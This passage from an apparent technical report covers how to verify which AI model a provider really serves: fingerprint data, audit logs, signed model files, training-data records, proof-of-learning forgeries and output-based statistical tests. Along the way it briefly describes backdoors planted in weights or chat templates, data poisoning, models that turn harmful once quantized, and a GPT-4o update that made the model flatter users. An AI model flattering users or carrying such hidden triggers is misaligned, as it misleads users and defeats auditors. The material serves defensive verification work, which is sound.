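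Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could identify a configuration over time. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 values for each of six OpenAI model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests to one name, with the same prompt, a fixed seed and temperature 0. They used one American account and one stable internet address throughout, so that any variation in the field would come from OpenAI's side.

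| Model name | Kind of name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated version | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated version | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated version | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated version | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

The field changes too often to be useful as an alarm. The chance that two randomly chosen observations have the same value is the sum of the squared shares of all the values, which can't be larger than the biggest share. At least 81% of random pairs would therefore differ even for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest name, and at least 92% would differ for gpt-4.1. Requests sent close together might match more often, but a verifier comparing a value from March with one from May would nearly always see a change.

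Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference, and the data support this. They also argue that the figures undermine the assumption that dated names lead to a consistent serving configuration. That is true if every change of label counts as a change of configuration, but OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the label encodes. Ristea and Mavroudis's own definition also requires the configurations to differ *materially*, and they did not compare the answers. A changed value shows that the backend had a different label, but the weights and the answers may have been the same.

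New weights are an unlikely explanation in the case of gpt-4o-2024-05-13. The model was nearly two years old, and OpenAI announced its retirement on 22 April, in the middle of the two-month study. The company probably had little reason to retrain it dozens of times in that period. Software updates and different groups of machines seem much more likely causes, and they may or may not have affected what users read.

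The overlaps between names are more informative. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and gpt-4.1 shared 156 of its 223 with its own dated version. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared none with any other name. This pattern would be expected if the label depended partly on the model and the aliases pointed where OpenAI's documentation said they did, but dedicated machines for each model could also produce it. The leftover values, 16 for gpt-4o and 67 for gpt-4.1, might be rare ones that the researchers happened not to see under the dated name, or they might come from requests that went elsewhere, and the counts don't distinguish between these explanations.

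Saving the text of the answers would have made the study much stronger. If answers under two labels differed no more than repeated answers under one label, the change would not have mattered for that prompt. Output-based monitoring makes this comparison directly, without needing a label.

vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, has a better documented fingerprint than OpenAI's. By default, vLLM builds it from its version number, the way it divides work between processors, and eight characters of a hash that covers the model's identity, quantization and other settings. A verifier who knows the expected settings can work out what the fingerprint should be. However, the operator can switch it off or replace it with any text, so a dishonest provider could copy the expected value.

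OpenAI now marks system_fingerprint as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface doesn't return it. Other evidence is disappearing too. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities or let customers set temperature or top-p.

### A log entry for one evaluation

Providers retire models and withdraw metadata, so a verifier has to save the evidence at the time of the test. The entry below is invented, but a customer of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface could have recorded the same fields in April 2026. In the example, an auditor gives the model an insurance policy and asks whether it covers flood damage.

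| Item | Recorded value | What it later helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model name | gpt-4.1 | Which of the provider's promises applied |
| Returned model name | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Where the alias pointed, according to the provider |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 09:30:12 UTC | Whether the test fell before, during or after a change or fault that the provider later disclosed |
| Region and endpoint | Request sent from Ireland to OpenAI's standard address | Whether a regional rollout or a reseller could explain a difference |
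| Account and service tier | Auditor's organisation ID; "default" requested and returned | Whether the account or type of processing differed between tests |
| Parameters | Temperature 0, seed 42, limit of 300 tokens, everything else left unset | Whether the tester changed a setting, or relied on a default that the provider changed |
| Prompt | Full text, plus its SHA-256 hash | Whether two tests used exactly the same input |
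| Metadata | Request ID, reason for stopping, 1,840 prompt tokens, system_fingerprint | Whether a filter cut the answer short, whether the input was processed differently, and which request the provider should look up |
| Output | The complete answer, with log probabilities | How the answers differ, and whether a new scoring method would change the result |

The auditor needs to keep the text of each prompt as well as its hash, because the hash shows whether two prompts match but can't be used to recover a lost one. The service tier should come from the response, because OpenAI warns that it can differ from the tier requested. If a field doesn't exist for a model, the auditor should note that in the log so that later readers know it wasn't forgotten.

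The number of prompt tokens is useful because the same text, run through the same template and tokenizer, should give the same count every time, even when the answers vary. Suppose the auditor repeats the test in July and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". If the hash still matches but the count has risen from 1,840 to 1,872, something between the auditor and the model has probably changed, such as the template, the tokenizer or the text that the provider adds. An unchanged count is weaker evidence, because a provider may leave its own hidden instructions out of the count.

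If the count is the same, the auditor has to consider ordinary variation. Twenty saved answers to the same prompt from April would be a far better basis for comparison than one. If all 20 answers were "Yes" in April and only three of 20 are in July, chance is very unlikely to explain the change. The auditor would still not know whether the cause was new weights, a filter or a fault in the serving software, but could send the provider the request IDs and ask.

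Someone who distrusts the auditor may also suspect that the auditor edited the log. Publishing a hash of the log on the day of the test would make later changes detectable, but it wouldn't show that the original entries were true. To check those entries, an outsider would need the provider to confirm the requests from its own records, if it still has them.

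## Fixing the model's files with hashes and signatures

A verifier who has the model's files can use hashes to check whether they match the ones the developer published, without relying on a provider's change log. Anyone can do this for open-weight models, whose files are free to download, but closed models require an auditor with access to the company's storage. The check takes little compute and is very hard to cheat, but it shows only whether the files match.

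### From a folder of files to a signed manifest

Suppose a hospital wants to run an open model with 70 billion weights on its own machines. At 16 bits per weight, the download is about 140 gigabytes. The first step is to list every file that can affect the model's answers. This list usually includes more than the weights.

| Typical file | What it holds | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00030.safetensors and 29 more | The weights | Alter any answer |
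| config.json | The network's dimensions and constants | Make the software compute a different function from the same weights |
| tokenizer.json | Rules for cutting text into tokens | Turn the same question into different numbers |
| chat_template.jinja | The markers and fixed text around each message | Add instructions that the user never sees |
| generation_config.json | Default sampling settings | Make answers more or less random |
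| adapter_model.safetensors | Extra weights from fine-tuning, if the model uses them | Change behaviour while the main weights stay the same |

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out the remaining steps. The publisher hashes each file, usually with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Hashing the files separately lets several processors share the work and lets users check only the files they need. The publisher then writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same files always produce the same list. A hash of the manifest, called a root hash, can identify the whole folder.

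Next, the publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature with the model. The hospital's software verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. It should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, since the serving software might load them. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter the files before publication. It also recommends checking the files after download and again just before loading.

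Checking a model's files adds almost no time if the software hashes them while they download. Kliukovkin (2026) timed this for KServe, a widely used system for running models, in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. A plain 140-gigabyte download took 37 minutes, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again.

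### What a signature adds

A hash can show that two files are identical, but not who made them. An attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can probably also replace the hash listed beside them. To guard against this, the publisher signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the holder of the secret key signed exactly these files.

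The hospital still has to decide whose signature it expects, because an impostor could tamper with a copy and validly sign it under their own name. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its Granite models, has users enter the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com when checking a signature. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the model-signing work at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have published "Llama" models. One belongs to Meta, and others to security researchers who wanted to show that a model's name proves nothing.

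Secret keys can leak, and many developers don't want to look after one for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets them sign with an existing login instead. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the service issues a certificate that is tied to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The service records the signature in a public log. The log can't stop a rogue employee from signing a model in the company's name, but the company can find the entry.

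A valid signature can also belong to the wrong version. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could swap in an older model that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. The hospital can prevent this by specifying the exact hash it expects. The attacker could also delete the signature, so the software must refuse to start if the signature is missing or invalid.

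### Merkle trees

With an ordinary hash of a 140-gigabyte file, nobody can check one part without reading the whole file. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the file in small blocks and then hashing the hashes. For a file with four blocks, A, B, C and D, the root is

H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

where H is the hash function. To check block C against the root, a verifier needs only H(D) and the combined hash of A and B.

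A 140-gigabyte file splits into about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes (4,096 bytes) each. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so after 26 rounds a single 32-byte root hash covers the whole file. Checking one block against the root requires 26 other hashes, or 832 bytes.

A computer can therefore check each block as it reads it, so it can detect changes made after the hospital verified the signature. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models on secure hardware, uses a Linux feature called dm-verity, which returns an error if a block doesn't match the root. Its tree groups 128 hashes at a time instead of two and uses about 0.8% extra storage. In Tinfoil's own tests on fast drives, these checks made loading a model take about 80% longer but didn't slow its responses to requests afterwards. Tying the root to a particular running machine requires hardware attestation, which a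 later section covers.

Checking a random sample of blocks is a poor way to save time. If an attacker has changed m of N blocks and the verifier checks k at random, the chance of finding at least one changed block is roughly 1 − e^(−km/N). *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) applies this to a model of 7 billion weights divided into 27 million blocks. If 100 blocks have been changed, the verifier has to check about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If only one has been changed, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance.

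### Who signs models in 2026

In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the main tool for signing models through OpenSSF. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) turned the tool's signature format into a standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signature sits in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models. They can sign with Sigstore, company certificates or ordinary keys.

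Few publishers are known to sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signs all Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although IBM's instructions describe the feature as experimental. Google's model hub, Kaggle, tried automatic signing, in which the hub signs each upload with the uploader's account identity, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

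Automatic checking is less advanced. In July 2026, Maruseac still described verification inside PyTorch and JAX, the software that loads many models, as future work. He also invited volunteers to add it to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on personal computers. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list a tool that checks signatures before a model runs, but Kliukovkin found that enforcement during downloads was still manual.

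On Hugging Face, a commit hash identifies a model's exact files without a signature. The site keeps each model in a Git repository, which records large weight files by their SHA-256 hashes, so the commit hash covers them too. A hospital that downloads the latest version may get different files next week, but if it specifies a commit, it will get the same files or an error. The hash doesn't prove who made the commit. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face supported signed commits but did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to trust the site's "verified" label.

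C2PA, a standard best known for recording the origin of photos and videos, also covers models. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a signed manifest that lists a model's files as "ingredients", each with a web address and a hash. A fine-tuned model's manifest also lists its base model and fine-tuning data as ingredients, so a reader can trace what the model was built from. One of the guidance's examples uses SHA-1, an older hash function that publishers should avoid. Since 2017, people have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could show an auditor one file and release the other.

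### When the hash changes but the model does not

Reordering a network's hidden units, as in the earlier example, changes the file's hash but not the function. A tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and one output shows why:

y = 5 · max(0, 2x − 1) + 7 · max(0, 3 − x)

A file could store each hidden unit as three numbers (its input weight, offset and output weight), giving 2, −1, 5, −1, 3, 7. Swapping the units gives −1, 3, 7, 2, −1, 5. For x = 2, the original network computes 15 + 7 and the swapped one computes 7 + 15, so both return 22. The outputs match for every x because the order of the two terms doesn't change their sum. A layer with only 10 hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each order gives the file a different hash.

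Someone could disguise a copy of a model by reordering its units. Recognising the copy requires testing whether one set of weights derives from another. A later section describes methods for doing this.

Converting a model to another file format also changes the hash, even if every weight keeps its value. Hashing the weights separately from the rest of the file can avoid the problem of differences in layout, but it doesn't help when the conversion quantizes the weights. This is common with GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. The developer publishes the original, and often somebody else makes the 4-bit version that people run. A signature from that person shows who made the file, but not that they converted the original faithfully.

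Outsiders can't always check a converted model file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it with certainty. Honest conversions can also produce different files on different machines. When Liu and Tsai converted the same model on an Apple computer and a Linux PC, using the default build of the same program on each, the files differed in three of four formats. The Apple build multiplied and added in one operation and rounded once, while the PC build rounded after each step. This changed 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file.

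Turning off the combined step made all four pairs of files identical, with no measurable loss of quality. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight published files from four Qwen models. They couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published details alone. When they added the compiler setting and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a PC. The conversions are therefore mostly repeatable if publishers record a few more settings.

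Accepting "nearly identical" files instead would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 2 million small random changes could go undetected among the legitimate differences in a model of 1.5 billion weights. They also showed that a few well-chosen changes can do damage. They slightly altered the weights for a single token, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical tests didn't detect the alteration.

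### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash doesn't show that a model is safe. If somebody plants a hidden trigger after the publisher signs the files, the hash will no longer match, but if the trigger was there before signing, it will. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies how attackers can plant triggers by changing a small share of the weights, using 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion weights. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

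Some attacks work even when the conversion is done honestly. Liu and Tsai cite 2025 work by Egashira and colleagues, who prepared full-precision models that behaved normally until someone quantized them. Repeating the conversion would reproduce the harmful file exactly, so the hashes would match. Liu and Tsai did not get the attack to work in a brief trial on a small model, so it may take some skill. Still, a hospital that runs a 4-bit version should test that version, even if the original has passed every test.

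A hash covers only the files included in it, and people often leave out the chat template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that open model hubs rarely sign the whole release, because people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that a GGUF file stores the template alongside the weights, and anyone with the file can change the template using ordinary editing tools. Hashing only the weights would miss such an edit, which a hash of the whole file would detect.

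Even an accidental template fault can have a large effect. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the open model Kimi K2 with vLLM. In a test of 4,000 requests, the engineer got 218 valid tool calls, which are instructions for other software to do something. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, got about 1,300. One cause was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text. After Moonshot corrected the template and the tokenizer's configuration, the engineer's count rose to about 1,000. These fixes didn't change the weights, so comparing only the weights' hashes would not have distinguished the broken model from the repaired one.

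A published hash identifies the files a remote service is supposed to run, but it doesn't prove that the provider loaded them. The provider could attach the correct hash to every answer while running a cheaper model.

Providers of closed models rarely publish a hash, though they could do so without revealing the weights. Tinfoil's customers, for example, can run private models under a public root hash. Users can't compute the hash themselves, but a provider that published one with every release would commit itself to particular files. An auditor who gained access a year later could check whether the stored files matched the published hash. If they didn't, the provider would have to show whether it had changed the model or only how it stored the weights.

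## Tracing the training data and training procedure

A matching hash shows which files a verifier has, but not how the developer made them. The hospital whose supplier claimed to have used version 3 of some medical records still can't tell whether it did. To check such a claim, a verifier needs records made during training and a way to test whether they are genuine.

### Why the weights do not reveal their origin

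Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the model's average error on that batch. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The finished file contains only the final weights.

Different examples can produce the same training step. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error on an example d is (w − d)²/2. The gradient for a batch is w minus the batch's average. The batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} both average 3, so they move w by the same amount, and nobody can tell from w which one the developer used. Such matches are much harder to find with billions of weights, but the problem remains in principle. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*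 (2021) describes how someone could replace examples in a training log with others so that the log still passes inspection.

Authors may want to know whether a developer trained on their books, and the developer may want to show that it didn't. Testers need to know whether their questions were in the training data, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill. Someone can also poison the training data by planting examples to make the model misbehave. A safety assessment may also depend on the training method. For example, an auditor with the training record of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users could have asked about its new reward signal before the release.

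### Datasets that change under the same name

The contents of many large datasets can change over time. LAION-5B, a widely used dataset for training image models, had 5.85 billion entries. LAION (2023), the non-profit behind it, explains that these were only links to content on the web. Anyone who trained on the dataset had to download the images and got whatever the links led to that day. By then, a site might have closed, replaced a picture or changed owners.

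An attacker can exploit this delay. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 10 popular datasets and described two ways to get malicious examples into them. One relies on content that changes after the dataset's creators list it. The other targets datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot may enter the dataset before a moderator removes it. The researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They added integrity checks to the most popular download program so that it could compare each file's hash with the original's. These checks keep out substituted files, but they also reject images that a website has only recompressed, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

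LAION computed image hashes in early 2023 in response to that work. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected child sexual abuse material, and LAION withdrew the dataset. It then compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations, which let it find matches without opening any links. LAION removed 2,236 matching links and announced a replacement, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). The new dataset came in two versions, which left out about 1.1% and 3.0% of the original entries because filters had also marked other content as unsafe. A paper that names "LAION-5B" could therefore refer to the original list or to a copy that somebody cleaned later, so the name alone doesn't show which images the model was trained on.

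Tracing a model's training data takes more than storing every document, because developers also filter their data and change the mixture during training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a broad pretraining mix, a later mix of high-quality data meant to start developing reasoning, and a large collection of scientific PDFs used to teach the models to handle long texts. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores its answers receive, so some of the training text is created only during the run.

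By 2026, secrecy was the main obstacle for outsiders trying to trace a model's training data and procedure. Fully open projects publish their data, but *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data origins, finds that major developers keep the data sources and training processes of their flagship models secret for commercial reasons. An outsider usually can't find out which version of a dataset such a developer used, because the developer hasn't named the dataset.

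### What a sufficient record contains

To check a training run, a verifier needs enough detail to repeat any part of it.

| Part of the record | What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hashes of the files actually used, after filtering | A dataset's name can cover several versions |
| Order and mixture | The examples in each batch and the share from each source | Nobody can repeat a step without its batch |
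| Code and software | The code's commit hash and the versions of all libraries | An update to a library can change the calculation |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, optimiser and random seeds | The seeds fix the starting weights and the shuffling |
| Hardware | Types of chip and driver | They affect how much rounding noise to expect |
| Checkpoints | Weights and optimiser state at regular intervals | A verifier can repeat one stretch without the rest |
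| Post-training | All of the above for every later stage, plus reward models and generated answers | An update may introduce a new method |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes putting much of this information into signed statements tied to the hash of the finished model, so that nobody can attach them to a different model. The developer can hash sensitive items, such as random seeds, to commit to them without publishing them. As with a signed bill of materials, the statements could still be false.

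Checkpoints take up the most space. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, so a full checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 84 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Saving 1,000 of them would take 84 terabytes, which is a lot for a university but manageable for a company that can afford to train such a model.

Olmo 3 shows that developers can publish nearly all of this information. Its release includes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development. Researchers can also download the model after each stage of post-training, which uses example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models adapt to the way users write, used several of these versions and listed the snapshot hash of each.

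The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its makers chose data they could release. A company that trains on licensed books or private conversations can't publish all of its training data, but it could keep the same kinds of records and show them to an auditor.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The notice set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

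The summary covers every stage of training, but in broad terms. For text, developers pick one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They must name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. For data licensed from rightsholders, they need only say that they have such licences and whether the data is text, images or something else. The European Commission, citing trade secrets, does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of data.

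A newspaper could use such a summary to learn that a developer had scraped its site, which is the kind of use the Commission intended. The summary would be of little use to a verifier, because two very different training runs could have the same one. Developers must update it every six months if they train further on new data, or sooner if the change is significant. A version that lasts only a few days, like the flattering version of GPT-4o, could be released and replaced before the summary changed. An update that uses a new method on the same data may not change the summary.

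### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using a training log as evidence that someone had done the training. They were thinking partly of ownership disputes, in which a thief would have the weights but not the log. The developer prepares the evidence during training:

1. Save the weights every k steps.
2. Record which examples went into each batch, and hash them.
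3. Record the settings used at each step.
4. Encrypt the log so that only the verifier can read it, then sign and publish it with a timestamp.

The verifier starts with the initial weights. If the developer claims they were random, the verifier can use a statistical test to check whether they follow the stated distribution. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own log. For the hospital's fine-tuned model, the verifier would need a log from the developer of the base model, who may never have kept one.

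Next, the verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the following k steps and compares the result, W′, with the next checkpoint in the log, W. The stretch passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is an allowance for rounding differences. To save work, the verifier checks only the stretches in which the weights moved most, because a forged log is likely to contain sudden jumps. Suppose a run makes one pass through its data in 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. Checking the five largest movements means repeating 500 steps, or 5% of the training, and seeing 5% of the data.

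### Forged training logs

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a convincing log from finished weights would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon challenged this, and the original team then found more serious problems. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which all seven members of that team helped write, presents forgeries that pass under a range of verification settings and take a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed.

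These forgeries exploit the allowance δ, which permits false steps as well as rounding noise. A forger who knows that the verifier checks the largest movements can also influence which stretches get checked. Choosing stretches at random would prevent that. Setting δ correctly is harder, because nobody has a precise model of how rounding noise affects training. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better theory of how neural networks learn.

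A developer that did train the model might also forge a log to hide some of the training data. It could replace a batch containing a copyrighted book with another batch that produces nearly the same weight update. If the altered log passed verification, it would seem to show that the model was never trained on the book.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether existing forgery methods would go undetected. They repeated honest training steps to measure the rounding noise and found that the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets δ close to the measured noise would therefore detect them. Finding a different batch that gives exactly the same step also looks hard. The equations may have infinitely many solutions, but each pixel of a real image must be a whole number from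 0 to 255, and they conjecture that finding a valid solution may be infeasible even for simple models. The log is therefore good evidence against known forgeries, but weaker evidence against future ones because nobody has proved the conjecture.

### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who want to use less compute than honest training requires. A developer hiding illegal data might be willing to use more. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) set out to catch such a developer too.

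Their method ties the random choices in training to the data. The developer hashes every example and combines the hashes into a seed:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a random number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one example produces an unrelated seed, and so an unrelated order, which means the developer can't finish training and then invent a dataset to fit the checkpoints.

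The verifier also needs a cheap way to test whether the model really saw the listed data. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly do better on text they have just trained on. They measure this as

M(d, W) = (average loss on text kept out of training) − (loss on d)

where the loss is a score for how badly the model with weights W predicts a text. For a genuine example, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Testing 1% of the examples this way, together with checking the order, costs about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Repeating suspicious stretches costs extra.

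In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, the memorisation test detected logs that joined two separate runs and logs with invented checkpoints. It could also detect when a developer had left out as little as 5% of the data from a stretch of training. It failed to detect additions, because the verifier can't test the model on text that the developer never disclosed. Repeating a stretch of training did reveal additions, even when they were computer code and made up only 5% of the data, but the verifier first had to pick the right stretch.

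Small additions of data to a few stretches of training can go undetected, so Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted triggers. This gap is serious because poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, according to 2025 work by Souly and colleagues cited in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). As datasets grow, the poison becomes a smaller share of the data and harder to find by sampling. The method also requires the developer to show the verifier its weights, data and code. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data the model hasn't produced yet.

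### Repeating a training run exactly

If two machines could produce identical weights, the verifier wouldn't need the tolerance δ, and forgers couldn't pass off discrepancies as rounding error. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) produced identical weights across three types of Nvidia GPU.

Their software calculates at 64-bit precision and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits, which removes most small differences between machines. Differences can remain when a value is near a rounding boundary. For example, if one machine gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way such values were rounded, and the auditor's machine rounds them the same way.

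An auditor who suspects cheating repeats the whole training run. The auditor and the developer each hash their checkpoints into a Merkle tree, and matching root hashes show that the weights agreed at every checkpoint. If the roots differ, they compare hashes down the tree, halving the range of checkpoints at each step. With 1,000 checkpoints, about 10 comparisons locate the first disagreement. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is wrong.

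The method made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. Each 512-token step of fine-tuning GPT-2 also produced about 20 megabytes of rounding log, although the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step. At the same rate per token, the log for the 8.8-billion-token run that Choi and colleagues studied would take up about 300 terabytes.

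The auditor must also pay for a second training run, so the method makes more sense for a disputed fine-tuning job than for a large model trained from scratch. At least one auditor has to be honest, and the developer has to share everything needed to repeat the run. Large models have to be trained across many machines, and Srivastava and colleagues left that case for future work.

### Cheaper checks and cryptographic proofs

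Newer methods also repeat parts of a run but make it harder to predict which parts. In *SciCheck* (2026), researchers commit to their checkpoints by publishing hashes. The verifier then picks which stretches to repeat using a random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. If 10% of the stretches are false, checking 44 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one.

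Liu and Sharma take a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and replay a random 1% of the steps while training is running. This moves most of the work to the developer, and a verifier can check the resulting certificate on a single processor core. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The certificate also lets a verifier check whether a particular text was in the training data, which would help settle disputes about test contamination.

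The method caught nearly all of Liu and Sharma's data tampering at levels known to poison a model, but they spread the changes evenly through the training run. If an attacker confined the changes to 10 steps, there would be about a 90% chance that none of them would be replayed. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that the developer must be unable to alter or imitate, which is hard to guarantee because the program runs on the developer's own machine.

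Cryptography could remove the need to trust such a program. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it is longer and more complex, and each step depends on the last. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step for a network of 10 million weights. Liu and Sharma cite a newer one that takes less than a second per step at that size, but large models have thousands of times more weights and train for many thousands of steps.

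*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that fine-tuning is a more realistic target because the developer can leave the base model fixed and train only a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that every example came from an approved dataset and that the developer didn't skip or reorder any steps. Such a proof could show the hospital that the supplier had used version 3 of the records, provided somebody had hashed that version beforehand.

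Some proofs with "training" in their name show less about how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model predicts texts that an auditor has chosen. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations the paper covers takes 131 seconds, however long training lasted. The proof is fast because it doesn't cover the training steps, so it can't show which data the developer used.

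Reinforcement learning remains the hardest stage to trace. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a log that links every action, reward and weight update in a chain of hashes. A verifier can replay the recorded actions in the same simulated environment and check that they produce the same rewards. This works when the environment is a program that behaves the same way each time. When the rewards come from users' ratings, as some did in the GPT-4o update, the verifier can't repeat this check and has to trust the developer's record of the ratings.

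## Testing a service against a trusted copy of the model

Suppose an insurer pays a provider to run an open-weight model for its chat window. The insurer can't hash the files on the provider's machines, but it can download the same model, check the hash of the download, run it on a rented GPU, and send the same questions to both the service and its own copy. If the provider runs the model it advertises, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance.

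Testers collect many answers from the service and from the trusted copy and compare their distributions, because simpler checks are unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B 100 questions with the temperature set to 0, and the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies. Benchmark scores hardly move when the model changes. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit quantized version scored 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher. Asking the model its name doesn't help either, since a quantized copy gives the same name as the original.

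### Setting up the test

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The tester starts by assuming that the provider is honest:

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt x in the chosen set

The tester then computes a number that tends to grow as the difference between P and Q increases, and reports a mismatch if the number is too large to be explained by chance. A small number doesn't show that the models are the same, because the tester may have collected too few answers to detect a difference.

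The test can only detect differences that affect the responses to its prompts. An insurer should include questions about policies, since a change that affects those answers may not affect poetry. More samples make differences easier to detect but cost more. The reference copy also has to use the same temperature, top-p, length limit and chat template as the service, and mismatches in these settings are a common cause of false accusations that the service is running a different model.

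The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how many services the tester examines. At a 5% rate, one honest service in 20 fails on average. Even at 1%, someone who tests 31 honest endpoints once each has a 27% chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

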